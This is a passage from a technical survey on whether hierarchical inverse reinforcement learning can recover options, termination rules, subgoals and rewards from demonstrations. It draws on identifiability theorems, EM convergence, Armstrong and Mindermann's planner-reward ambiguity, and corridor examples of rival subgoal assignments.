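The exit value is $v_M$. Putting both into the worker's formula gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_o(a \mid s) + \lambda_M \log \mu(o \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \big(1-\psi_o(s')\big) \lambda_M \log \mu(o \mid s') + v_M(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_M(s')$$

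Everything except $v_M$ is known, and $v_M$ enters in the same way for every option. In the town of 25 junctions, a shared reward therefore reduces the free values from 125 to 25. Adding options can't reduce this number further, because shaping the reward also changes every exit value by the matching amount, so the options' different endings don't help identify the reward as different environments can.

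The formula lets the observer test for a shared reward. If the reward is shared, the known terms must be equal for both options, which gives 100 equations in this town, one for each junction and move. If the terms differ by more than errors in the estimated policies can explain, the two levels do not share a reward under this model of choice. The observer must know $\lambda$ and $\lambda_M$ to run the test, since wrong values could make a shared reward look like separate ones.

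Endings are more informative if the workers share a reward but ignore everything after their own option, so that every exit value is zero. Each option then acts like a separate environment, with its own places where later rewards stop counting. In the two-junction town, with one option ending at each junction, the equations for the four unknown values have rank 3, which leaves one free number instead of the two that a single option would leave. A town with more junctions and moves might leave none, but the observer would have to check the rank of its equations.

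## When the segmentation itself can be recovered

The rewards stay ambiguous even to an observer who knows every option and its policy. An observer with only a log of states and actions must first identify the options, and unlimited data is not always enough to do that.

The clearest failure occurs when every option ends at each step. The manager then chooses afresh every time, and the log shows only the average of the option policies:

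$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_o \mu(o \mid s)\, \pi_o(a \mid s)$$

A driver who goes north half the time at a junction might be choosing between "always north" and "always south", or between "75% north" and "25% north", or following a single policy with no options. Records of any length look the same in all three cases. OptionGAN picks its option from the current state alone, so something other than the demonstrations, such as its training penalties, must determine how it splits the behaviour.

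### Two steps are not enough

If options last longer than one step, successive actions are related, and this gives the observer something to work with. Take one state, two actions (north and south) and two options that the manager picks equally often. Each option takes its own favoured action with probability $q$ and ends with probability $\psi$ at each step, after which the manager may pick it again. Compare two models:

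- In model 1, each option always takes its own action ($q = 1$) and ends with probability 0.8.
- In model 2, each option takes its favoured action 75% of the time and ends with probability 0.2.

If no option ends between two actions that are $k$ steps apart, the actions agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. If one does end, they agree half the time. Together this gives

$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2q-1)^2 (1-\psi)^k$$

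In both models, successive actions agree 60% of the time and half of all actions are north. Even a million two-step records therefore could not distinguish short, precise options from long, noisy ones. Three-step records can, because actions two steps apart agree 52% of the time in model 1 and 58% in model 2.

| Three successive actions | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 36% | 39% |
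| One change, after the first action | 24% | 21% |
| One change, after the second action | 24% | 21% |
| Two changes | 16% | 19% |

An observer can recover the numbers by defining $c = (2q-1)^2$ and $\lambda = 1-\psi$. Agreement between neighbours gives $c\lambda = 0.2$ in both models, while agreement two steps apart gives $c\lambda^2 = 0.04$ in model 1 and 0.16 in model 2. Dividing the second value by the first gives $\lambda = 0.2$ in model 1 and 0.8 in model 2, which then determines $c$. An observer who sees only two steps knows only the product $c\lambda$, which also fits options that never end and take their favoured action 72% of the time. Even with three steps, an observer who checks only whether the first and third actions agree needs about 750 independent records to pick the right model 95% of the time.

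### Three views of one hidden label

The example is a hidden Markov model, in which the hidden option follows a Markov chain and each action depends only on the current option. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, explain why three observations matter. The three actions are independent given the option in force at the middle step, so each provides separate evidence about that option. The argument rests on a theorem by Kruskal about three-way tables. Kruskal also pointed out that a two-way table has no unique decomposition into two or more hidden classes.

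For each view $j$, write a matrix with one row per option, containing the distribution of that view given the option. Let $I_j$ be the largest number such that every set of $I_j$ rows is linearly independent. If all $K$ options occur and

$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2K + 2,$$

the table determines everything up to renaming. Two options need $I_j = 2$ in every view, which means that the options must give different distributions each time. If every option ends at each step, the first and third actions carry no information about the middle option, and the condition fails.

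For a hidden Markov model with $m$ possible observations, Allman and colleagues prove that $2k+1$ consecutive steps suffice if

$$\binom{k+m-1}{m-1} \ge K$$

With two actions, recovering two options takes three steps and recovering five takes nine. With four actions, five steps are enough to recover five options. The guarantee is "generic", meaning it can fail for a set of parameter values of measure zero. A hierarchy close to that set, such as one whose options end at 99% of steps, still takes enormous records to recover. The observer must also know $K$ in advance.

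A model can have infinitely many solutions even when the data provide more numbers than it has unknowns, so counting equations cannot replace such a theorem. Allman and colleagues describe one with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations, where the data provide 15 numbers for 14 unknowns. They also warn that a restricted family of models could lie entirely among the exceptions to a generic guarantee, so a guarantee for hidden Markov models does not automatically cover options.

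### Junctions, turns and state-dependent endings

In an option model, the junction affects both the driver's turn and the chance that the option ends, and the turn determines the next junction. An observer can handle this by comparing only records that pass through the same three junctions. The observer divides the frequency of each sequence of turns by the transition probabilities, which factor out of the sum over hidden histories. This leaves a three-way table of turns, with the option at the middle junction as the hidden class, and the same rank condition applies. This argument is not a published result, but it follows from Kruskal's theorem and the likelihood of an option model.

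The comparison works if different turns can lead to the same next junction, as in a grid where moves sometimes fail. On ordinary roads, fixing the three junctions also fixes the first two turns. Only the third turn can vary, so the table shrinks to a single row. The observer then needs longer records of trips that reach the same places by different routes, and whether those are enough depends on the map.

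*Learning Markov Processes with Latent Variables* (Higgins and Jochmans, 2025) studies a more general problem, in which two variables together form a Markov chain but the observer records only one. Under certain conditions, four or more consecutive observations determine the transition probabilities and the starting distribution, up to renaming the hidden values. An option model has this form, because the state and action are recorded and the option is hidden. This is true even when an option's ending depends on the state. The theorem's conditions still have to hold for the particular hierarchy, and they fail when every option ends at each step, because that case has no unique answer.

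An observer who works junction by junction could also use labels inconsistently, so that label 1 means "petrol" at one junction and "airport" at the next. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) analyses the same problem for hidden actions in video. It proves that the labels will be consistent if each action's effect varies continuously with the scene, different actions always have different effects, and the scenes in which each action occurs form one connected region. Separate junctions lack this continuity.

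We can instead use the persistence of options to match names between junctions. If there are two options and they do not both end at every step, "petrol" is always more likely to be active at the next junction if it is active now than if "airport" is active now. Swapping the names at the next junction alone would reverse this inequality, and no option model allows that.

### Endings followed by the same choice

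An observer who knows how often each option is replaced by another may still be unable to determine the termination probabilities. A change from option $o$ to a different option $o'$ has probability $\psi_o(s)\,\mu(o' \mid s)$. With two options, the observer knows two of these probabilities in each state but has three unknowns, which are the two termination probabilities and the manager's probability of choosing "petrol".

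Suppose the active option switches to the other with probability 0.1 per step, as in model 2. This could happen if the manager chooses evenly between the two options and each ends with probability 0.2. It could also happen if the manager chooses "petrol" 80% of the time, "petrol" ends with probability 0.5, and "airport" ends with probability 0.125. The records are identical in both cases because they don't show when an option ends and the manager chooses it again. The earlier comparison had a unique answer only because it assumed that the manager picks both options equally often.

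This affects the manager's reward, which depends on $\log \mu$. The manager's log-odds for "petrol" are 0 in the first explanation and 1.39 in the second. Records that begin with a fresh choice at the same junction would distinguish the two explanations. A third option would also do so, provided that all the rates are positive. The manager would then switch from "petrol" to "airport" or "hotel" in proportion to its probabilities for those two, and comparing such ratios across the three options determines $\mu$ and then every $\psi_o$. Option-GAIL avoids the problem by assuming that the manager never picks the same option twice in a row.

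### A known model with uncertain boundaries

Even an observer who knows the model exactly cannot always tell where one option ends and the next begins in a particular record. Suppose model 2 is correct, the observer knows all its numbers, and the driver goes north at every step except one, when he goes south. However long the runs north before and after that step, there is a 92% chance that the driver was following the option favouring north when he turned south, and an 8% chance that he was following the other option. More rides would not change these figures. Under model 1, he was certainly following the other option at that step.

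### Switching between rules of motion

Continuous motion is easier to take apart than a choice between two turns. An even mixture of two different bell curves cannot equal any other finite mixture of bell curves, whereas an even mixture of two coins can equal many other mixtures of coins. Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, build on this fact. In their basic model, a hidden label $k$ selects a rule for the next position:

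$$x_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(m_k(x_t),\, \Sigma_k(x_t)\big)$$

One proof treats a record of $T$ steps, each with one of $K$ labels, as a mixture of $K^T$ label sequences. It shows that the records determine the number of labels, the rules and the probabilities of the sequences, up to renaming the labels. The rules must differ, and their means and covariances must be analytic, so their values on any small region determine them everywhere. The labels may follow any pattern in time, as long as the motion does not affect them.

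The rules in an option model can differ, as the theorem requires, but finite actions violate the Gaussian assumption, and state-dependent endings violate the assumption that labels do not depend on the motion. HIRL's linear rules for robot movement satisfy the Gaussian and analytic conditions, but its subtasks end when the robot reaches a region, so the theorem does not cover them either.

Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, let the next label depend on the current position. To recover the switching probabilities, they add three conditions:

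- in some region, every label is more likely to persist than to change;
- for each label there is a history that makes it more probable than all the others together, and these histories all end at the same point;
- the switching probabilities are analytic functions of position.

Options can satisfy conditions much like those on persistence and histories. A driver may reach one junction from the hotel or from the petrol station, and each approach may suggest a different option. The evidence has to be fairly strong. In an example with three rules of motion and no initial preference between them, the log-likelihood of a single step must be more than 0.69 higher under the right rule than under either of the others, even if labels almost never change. The margin was 5 at one endpoint but 0.67 at another, where the observer would need a longer history.

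A finite action set violates the Gaussian assumption in this theorem too. The analytic condition is a problem even for a robot with continuous motion, because it excludes any option that never ends before it reaches its subgoal. Such an option has zero termination probability until then, and an analytic function that is zero throughout a region must be zero everywhere.

The 2026 paper tests its method, ΩSDS, on simulated videos of a ball in a box. The hidden label is one of four directions of travel, and it changes when the ball hits a wall. The table gives the F1 score, which measures how well the inferred labels agree with the true ones and equals 1 for a perfect match.

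| Method | Observed frames | Predicted later frames |
|---|---|---|
| ΩSDS, switching depends on position | 1.000 | 0.932 |
| ΩSDS, switching ignores position | 0.867 | 0.362 |
| iSDS, the 2023 method | 0.819 | 0.345 |
| SNLDS, switching depends on position | 0.998 | 0.913 |

Letting position affect the switching made a large difference, especially for prediction. The identifiability guarantee may have mattered much less, since SNLDS, an older method designed without one, did almost as well. This test also lies outside the full guarantee for the switching rule, because a sudden change of direction at a wall is not analytic.

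### Several demonstrators

Differences between agents can also help separate hidden choices. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, considers recordings that omit the actions but are labelled with who produced them. In Schur's example, a video shows a television changing channel, but not whether someone is using the remote or the set is faulty. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers can affect the set only through the remote, the difference must come from their choices.

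For options, let the option play the part of the hidden action and the driver's turn the part of its visible effect. If $w_e(o \mid s)$ is how often driver $e$ has option $o$ in force at junction $s$, then

$$P(a \mid s, e) = \sum_o w_e(o \mid s)\, \pi_o(a \mid s)$$

State-dependent endings are not a problem here, because they change only $w_e$. But the formula uses one turn at a time, so we can't use it to infer when options end. It also works only if all drivers carry out each option in the same way, which would not hold if they had personal habits. Each junction needs at least as many possible turns as there are options, so a junction with two exits can separate only two options. We also can't distinguish two options where they prescribe the same turns.

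The drivers must also differ enough to be what Schur calls "sufficiently scattered". This implies that each option has at least one driver who never uses it at that junction. A Boltzmann manager usually breaks this condition because it gives every option some probability, but drivers with strong preferences may come close to meeting it.

Schur's method selects the explanation whose hidden actions differ least in their effects, from all those that fit. Suppose one driver goes north 70% of the time and another 40%. With two options, the method concludes that the options are "70% north" and "40% north" and that each driver uses only one of them. If the drivers actually mix "90% north" and "20% north", this answer is wrong but still fits every record. The theorem needs such a strong condition because the driver's identity and the turn are only two views of the option. Where the next turn supplies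 a third view, Kruskal's theorem may apply without that condition.

Economists have related results for hidden types that stay fixed. Bunting (2022), in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, gives conditions under which short records of many people's choices determine how a permanent hidden trait varies among them, without assuming a shape for its distribution. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) covers people whose available alternatives are hidden from the observer. Three choices from the same hidden set are enough for identification, given a linear independence condition. These results suit an agent that keeps one intention throughout the record, but not one that switches options partway through, unless the observer already knows which choices belong together.

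### Whether EM finds the right answer

Even when only one hierarchy fits unlimited data, an algorithm may not find it. The convergence theorem that Zhang and Paschalidis prove for EM puts a bound on its error. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters and $\theta^{(n)}$ the estimate after $n$ rounds. For a long enough record, with high probability,

$$\lVert \theta^{(n)} - \theta^* \rVert \le \kappa^n \lVert \theta^{(0)} - \theta^* \rVert + \frac{\Delta}{1-\kappa}$$

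Here $\kappa$ bounds the fraction of the error that remains after a round with unlimited data, and $\Delta$ is the extra error from a finite record. If $\kappa = 0.5$, $\Delta = 0.01$ and the starting guess is 0.17 away from the truth, the bound is about 0.025 after five rounds and never falls below 0.02.

The theorem requires $\kappa < 1$, a starting guess near the truth, a model of the correct form, and a single best answer to each M-step in the neighbourhood of the truth. These conditions assume local identifiability rather than prove it. If a second hierarchy nearby produced the same records, a round of EM with unlimited data would leave that hierarchy unchanged, but $\kappa < 1$ means that every such round moves the estimate closer to the truth. The theorem does not rule out a hierarchy farther away that produces the same records.

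In Zhang and Paschalidis's model, a continuing option sometimes fails at random, and the observer must also know how often this happens. These failures make the influence of earlier options fade. The theorem also requires every policy and termination probability to be strictly between 0 and 1, so it does not cover an option that is certain to end at the petrol station.

In their test with four positions in a row, a move to the left leads with equal probability to any position on that side or to the current one, and a move to the right works the same way. Both moves can therefore leave the agent where it is, which gives the overlap that the three-junction argument needs. Only three numbers are unknown:

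| | True value | Starting guess |
|---|---|---|
| Manager picks the option for the nearer end | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Worker moves in its option's direction | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Option ends once it has reached its own end of the row | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Elsewhere, the probability that an option ends is one minus the last probability, and a continuing option fails with probability 0.1. Zhang and Paschalidis averaged the error over 50 simulated records at each of three record lengths. Longer records gave smaller errors. The error fell exponentially at first, which matches the theorem, although they could not verify that $\kappa < 1$ even here.

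The late rise in average error came from records on which EM converged to bad stationary points, where the likelihood is locally flat but the parameters are wrong. EM is designed never to lower the likelihood, so on those records the fit could keep improving while the estimate got worse. Early stopping helps in principle, but an observer who does not know the true parameters cannot tell when the error starts to rise. The task was also very small, with only three unknown probabilities. A town with 25 junctions, four turns at each and two options has 225.

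## Different subgoal assignments for the same behaviour

Even a short walk in a straight line can fit several subgoal assignments. Suppose an agent on a long line of cells takes three steps to the right, from A through B and C to D, and stops, and that its last subgoal was D. B and C may each have been a subgoal or just a cell on the way, which gives four assignments. A walk of $n$ steps passes $n-1$ cells between the first and the last, so it has $2^{n-1}$ assignments. This example does not come from a published study; its numbers follow from the Boltzmann formula.

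In the first case, the worker receives a reward of −1 per step, without discounting. At distance $d$ from its subgoal, its return is $-d$ if it goes right and $-(d+2)$ if it goes left first. The difference is 2 at any distance, so with $\beta = 1$ the worker goes right 88% of the time at every cell. All four assignments give the walk a probability of 0.68. More walks would not help distinguish the assignments, because they all predict the same move probabilities at every cell.

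Now let the worker receive a reward of 1 on arrival, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 10$. Going right is worth $0.9^{d-1}$ and going left $0.9^{d+1}$, so

$$P(\text{right} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-1.9 \times 0.9^{\,d-1})}$$

This is 0.870 at distance 1, 0.847 at distance 2 and 0.823 at distance 3. The worker is more decisive when it is closer to its subgoal, so the moves alone are most probable under the assignment with the most subgoals. The order reverses if the manager picks each subgoal at random from the next three cells, because every extra subgoal multiplies the probability by another 1/3.

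| Subgoals | Moves alone | Moves and manager's choices | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.607 | 0.202 | 55% |
| B, D | 0.641 | 0.071 | 19% |
| C, D | 0.641 | 0.071 | 19% |
| B, C, D | 0.658 | 0.024 | 7% |

The order reverses again if the manager picks the next cell 98% of the time and each of the other two 1% of the time. The three one-step subgoals are then about 100 times as likely as the single subgoal. The order depends on the assumptions about the worker and the manager, even though the walk is the same in every case.

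A few hundred walks could show whether this worker is heading for D or has one-step subgoals, but only if every subgoal gives the same reward. A worker heading for D takes a wrong step 18% of the time at A and 13% of the time at C, while a worker with one-step subgoals starts each leg with the same 13% chance of a wrong step. Suppose instead that the rewards are 0.81 for B, 0.9 for C and 1 for D. These are the values of standing in each cell on the way to D, so a worker with all three subgoals behaves exactly like a worker with the single subgoal D, even after a wrong step, and no number of walks along this corridor can distinguish them.

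### Three explanations of a detour

The corridor now has a second row of cells beside it, with A′ next to A, B′ next to B and so on. The agent walks from A to B, crosses to B′, continues to C′, crosses back to C and ends at D, taking five steps instead of the three it needed. The manager may have sent the worker to C′, the worker's own reward may have discouraged the direct step from B to C, or the worker may have made a mistake at B. The table gives one pair of rewards for each explanation, along with the probability of the path for a worker with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting.

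| Explanation | Manager's reward | Worker's reward | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's order | for visiting C′ and then D | −1 per step until the current subgoal | 0.064 |
| Worker's preference | for reaching D | −1 per step, but −4 from B to C | 0.100 |
| Worker's error | for reaching D | −1 per step | 0.014 |

These probabilities leave out how often a manager would give such an order or a worker would have such a preference. The path is 4.4 times as probable under an order to visit C′ as under an error, but the error is still the more probable explanation if the manager orders that stop on fewer than about 19% of walks. The path is most probable under the preference, but the size of that preference can be chosen freely, since any penalty above 3 makes the worker favour the detour.

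If the agent makes the same detour twenty times in a row, occasional slips are no longer a plausible explanation. A lasting mistake is still plausible, because a worker that wrongly believes the step from B to C costs 4 makes exactly the same moves as a worker that really dislikes the step. A habit, like that of the taxi driver in Cundy and Filan's test, is also a plausible explanation.

### Goals and planning in one policy

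The false belief and the real dislike are an example of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, published at NeurIPS 2018) that an agent's behaviour is not enough to separate what it wants from how it plans. They describe an agent as a pair $(p, R)$. The planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

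Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer perfect knowledge of the agent's policy $\pi$ and of the environment. Every reward still fits, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. An assistant meant to serve the agent therefore has no safe plan. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any plan there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible plan could.

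The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy:

- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
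- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

These three pairs are about as simple as possible. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so any pair that fits becomes a program for $\pi$ with little extra code. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$, and these three need only that program and a few extra lines. Simplicity also hardly distinguishes a reward from its opposite, because reversing both the reward and the way the planner uses it leaves the policy unchanged and adds very little code. The argument assumes a programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann find that measures that count running time do not solve the problem either.

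Finally, they argue that the pair most people would consider sensible is more complex than these three. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias, including how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine, and why. It also depends on judgements about rationality that differ between cultures and even within one person. They call this a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument, because a pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce a complicated policy. In a corridor of a thousand cells, "go to D by the shortest route" is much shorter than a list of a thousand moves. The problem of the sign remains even if the conjecture is false, since "avoid D, and always make the worst move for that purpose" is nearly as short.

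Two theories of physics can also make identical predictions forever. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that it then makes no practical difference which one we use. The choice between goals does matter, because an assistant would take someone who wants to reach D to a different place from someone who wants to avoid D.

A second environment can remove shaping terms but not this ambiguity, because a planner that ignores its reward could produce any behaviour there too.

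Armstrong and Mindermann consider agents with one level. The same walk from A to D has more possible explanations when the agent has a manager and a worker, each with a reward and a way of planning.

| Manager | Order | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| wants D | "go to D" | obeys |
| wants to avoid D, but chooses the worst order for that | "go to D" | obeys |
| wants D and knows that this worker does the opposite | "go left", withdrawn at D | does the opposite |
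| wants nothing | any | ignores the order and wants D |
| wants three steps to the right, one at a time | "one step right", three times | obeys |

The descriptions are about equally short, so simplicity gives little reason to choose one. They can attribute the same purpose to either the manager or the worker, and they can have the manager order the opposite of what it wants.

### Assumptions from outside the record

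Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs normative assumptions to infer the goals. These are assumptions about the reward or the planner that do not follow from behaviour. Hierarchical IRL already makes several. A positive $\beta$ at both levels excludes managers and workers that seek the worst outcome. Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding excludes a worker that ignores its orders to pursue its own goal. The observer cannot check either assumption against the moves alone, but both are open to debate on other grounds.

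Banning the three strange pairs by name is not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer could divide the states into two groups, then use the reward-ignoring planner in one group and the planner that maximises immediate reward in the other. The resulting pair is also simple and gives the observer no useful information. Useful assumptions have to specify what sensible goals and sensible errors look like.

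Knowledge of how the agent works can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, whose strong hand loses only if her opponent Bob has both of the remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and be relying on the odds of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, having guessed from his manner that he has the tens. An observer could tell which by inspecting her program. In the first case it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above half, and in the second it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half.

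An engineer can look for a manager's subgoals in the same way. HIRO, for example, stores its current subgoal and passes it to the worker as an input. The observer still has to establish that the stored quantity means what its name suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about the variables in Alice's program, and add that with a person, the observer would first have to find the corresponding parts of the brain.

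People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. An observer could build these assumptions into a model. The close match between people's judgements and the subgoal model of Nakahashi and colleagues suggests that this is feasible for simple errands. However, people who share a bias can agree on the same wrong subgoal, so their agreement does not show that their judgements are correct.

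### Fewest subgoals and shortest description

Researchers often use a general rule to choose between subgoal assignments that fit the behaviour equally well. The simplest rule is to prefer the fewest subgoals, which assumes that managers rarely give orders they could have left out. This rule fails for a courier who has to drop off a letter at B on the way to D. The courier walks the same straight line as somebody with no letter, so the rule always removes B. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) uses a softer version, a training term that encourages fewer skills per recording. The researcher sets the term's weight, so the number of skills depends partly on that choice.

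Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, explain why some such rule is necessary. One skill per recording and one skill per step can both reproduce the data perfectly, so likelihood cannot choose between them. Their method, LOVE, looks for the skills that give the shortest description of the recordings while still fitting them well. The length of the description is

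$$n_s \times \mathcal{H}(z)$$

where $n_s$ is the average number of skills per recording, and the entropy $\mathcal{H}(z)$ is the average number of bits needed to name one.

Suppose a corridor forks into two branches, and an agent walks to the end of each equally often. With one skill for each end, a walk takes one bit to describe. If the fork is also a subgoal, each walk needs two skills. Half of all the skills used are "go to the fork" and a quarter lead to each end, so the entropy is 1.5 bits per skill and a walk takes three bits. LOVE's measure therefore favours leaving out the fork, even if the agent stops there every time to drop off a letter. More generally, LOVE tends to merge subgoals that always occur together.

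A full description must also include the skills, which LOVE does not count directly. At one bit per step, storing two complete routes takes 30 bits, while storing the shared stretch and two branches takes 20. Making the fork a subgoal therefore saves 10 bits of storage but adds 2 bits per walk. The shortest description includes the fork as a subgoal if the observer has fewer than five walks and leaves it out if there are more than five, even though the agent's goals are the same in both cases.

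LOVE also requires every skill to last at least three steps during training, because the algorithm has difficulty moving away from one-step skills once it starts using them. Under this restriction, the walk from A to D could only be a single skill.

Compression has a different justification when the aim is to train a new agent. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) measured how much experience learners needed with LOVE's skills, as a fraction of what they needed without them. The fraction was 0.00023 on the CompILE2 task but 0.73 on a small Rubik's cube. The cube's solutions are also much harder to compress, scoring 0.81 on the paper's measure of this difficulty, compared with 0.15 for CompILE2. When solutions share little structure, a compression rule can extract less from them. The theorem in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) shows that, if successful runs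 are built from reusable skills, skills that compress a sample of those runs well should also compress future successful runs from the same source. It does not show that the agent that produced the runs used those skills.

### Bottlenecks, reuse and the cost of planning

Another common rule places subgoals at bottlenecks, such as doorways. One measure is betweenness, which counts how often a state lies on the shortest routes between other states. If $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number that pass through $v$, then

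$$b(v) = \sum_{s \ne t,\; s,t \ne v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

The rule assumes that managers choose subgoals according to the layout of the map. If A to D are the second to fifth cells in a corridor of seven, C is the middle cell and has the highest betweenness. Adding two cells at the far right, which the agent never visits, moves the highest score from C to D, although nothing about the agent has changed. The end cells always score zero, so under the rule an end cell would never be a subgoal, even if the agent went there to fetch something.

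In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues note that bottlenecks depend on how states connect, not on the agent's reward. Bottlenecks are therefore useful to a learner with many tasks, but an observer could also find them without watching the agent. They add that, with some exceptions, researchers do not understand well how aiming for bottlenecks helps increase reward or speed up planning.

A rule based on reuse assigns subgoals to places that the agent visits repeatedly across many tasks. It assumes that the agent has a stock of subtasks and combines them in different ways. An agent that lives at the closed end of the corridor passes the next cell on every outing, so the rule would make that cell a subgoal even if the agent has no interest in it. Recordings with different starting points and routes make this mistake less likely. The rule would also miss an errand that the agent ran only once.

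There is some direct evidence about which rule works best when the agent is a person. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals to keep both their routes and their planning short. In their model, the best set of subgoals is the one with the lowest average, over all the tasks in an environment, of route length plus the planning algorithm's running time. In a test with 806 participants on 30 small networks, this account fitted the responses better than two rivals, one of which was based on the shortest description with reusable subtasks. Betweenness fitted best of all, and their account can justify it as a shortcut. These results are a good reason to expect subgoals at bottlenecks when a person is planning on a small network, but they are weaker evidence about mice or robots.

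Their account also shows that the best subgoals depend on how the worker plans. On an open grid, a subgoal halfway along the route reduces the work for two systematic search methods. It increases the work for a worker that wanders at random, because that worker could easily have reached the goal without passing the halfway point. In the corridor, the best subgoals similarly depend on whether the search starts again from the beginning each time it looks one step farther or remembers the cells it has covered. This result counts every move the worker considers when it searches equally far in both directions.

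| Subgoals | Search that starts again | Search that remembers |
|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 6 |
| B, D or C, D | 8 | 6 |
| B, C, D | 6 | 6 |

A manager that wants to reduce planning would give the first worker three one-step subgoals, the opposite of what the rule of fewest subgoals predicts. With the second worker, it would have no reason to prefer any of the four assignments. The observer can therefore use the amount of planning as a tie-breaker only if they know how the worker plans, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone does not reveal this.

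### Harmless and harmful differences

Lazzati and Metelli note that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the behaviour and then plan as if it were the true one. Whether this is safe depends on the intended use, and the same applies to picking a decomposition. The table compares pairs of explanations that fit the same record.

| Explanations | When they would lead to different results |
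|---|---|
| "Option 1" and "option 2", or the same options with their names swapped | never |
| Subgoal D, or subgoals B, C and D paying 0.81, 0.9 and 1 | if a shortcut from A to D opens and the orders stay the same |
| The manager orders a stop at C′, or the worker dislikes the step from B to C | if the manager no longer needs the stop |
| The worker dislikes that step, or wrongly believes it is costly | if the worker learns the true cost |
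| The manager wants D, or wants to avoid D and chooses badly | if somebody tries to help the manager |

The extra subgoals in the corridor do not worsen predictions of further walks there, but they matter to an observer who wants to know how the agent would use a shortcut.

The most serious mistake is to overlook one of the worker's own goals. Suppose the observer concludes that the manager wanted a visit to C′, when the worker was actually avoiding the step from B to C. A new manager who cares only about reaching D quickly would then expect the same worker to go straight there in three steps. The worker would usually go through C′ instead and take five steps, and it would tend to make a similar detour under any other order whose direct route includes the step from B to C.

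## Experiments that separate rival decompositions

An observer who can act on the agent or its surroundings can often create a situation in which two explanations predict different moves. Such a situation may never arise in ordinary behaviour, so an observer who can only watch may never be able to tell the explanations apart.

Suppose an agent stands in cell 1 of a long line of numbered cells. Under one hypothesis, its manager has just ordered the worker to cell 2 and will order it to cell 4 next. Under the other, the manager has ordered it straight to cell 4. As in the corridor calculation, the worker steps towards an adjacent subgoal with probability 0.870 and towards one three cells away with probability 0.823. If nobody interferes, a first step to the right favours cell 2 by only 1.06 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

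Now the observer moves the agent to cell 3, between the two candidate subgoals. A step to the right has probability 0.870 if the subgoal is cell 4 and 0.130 if it is cell 2, so it favours cell 4 by about 6.7 to 1. A step to the left favours cell 2 by the same amount. Because the worker is noisy, 13% of these tests point to the wrong cell, but two tests that agree give odds of 45 to 1. Moving the agent to cell 5 instead would be much less informative, because both subgoals lie to the left and a step in that direction would again give odds of only 1.06 to 1. This example and the other corridor tests below are illustrations, not published experiments, and their numbers follow from the Boltzmann formula.

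### Whether the subgoal survives the move

The displacement test assumes that the agent still has the same subgoal after the move. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) uses call-and-return execution, in which an agent that has started an option follows it until it terminates. Under that rule, the agent keeps its subgoal unless the option terminates in the cell where the agent lands.

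A manager that detects the move may choose again. Suppose that from cell 3 it would always order "cell 4", because its final goal lies to the right. The table shows how much one step is worth in that case.

| Chance that the manager replans | A step right favours cell 4 by | A step left favours cell 2 by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.7 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

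The observer can check for replanning by starting some fresh trials with the agent in cell 3. If displaced agents go left more often than agents that start there, something from before the move still affects their behaviour. If the two groups behave alike, either the manager replanned or the subgoal was already cell 4, and the observer can't tell which from this comparison.

The order might also be relative, such as "one cell to the right". From cell 1 that means cell 2, but a worker that applies it from cell 3 will walk to cell 4. HIRO's relative subgoals avoid this problem because they keep the target fixed.

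### Changing one level at a time

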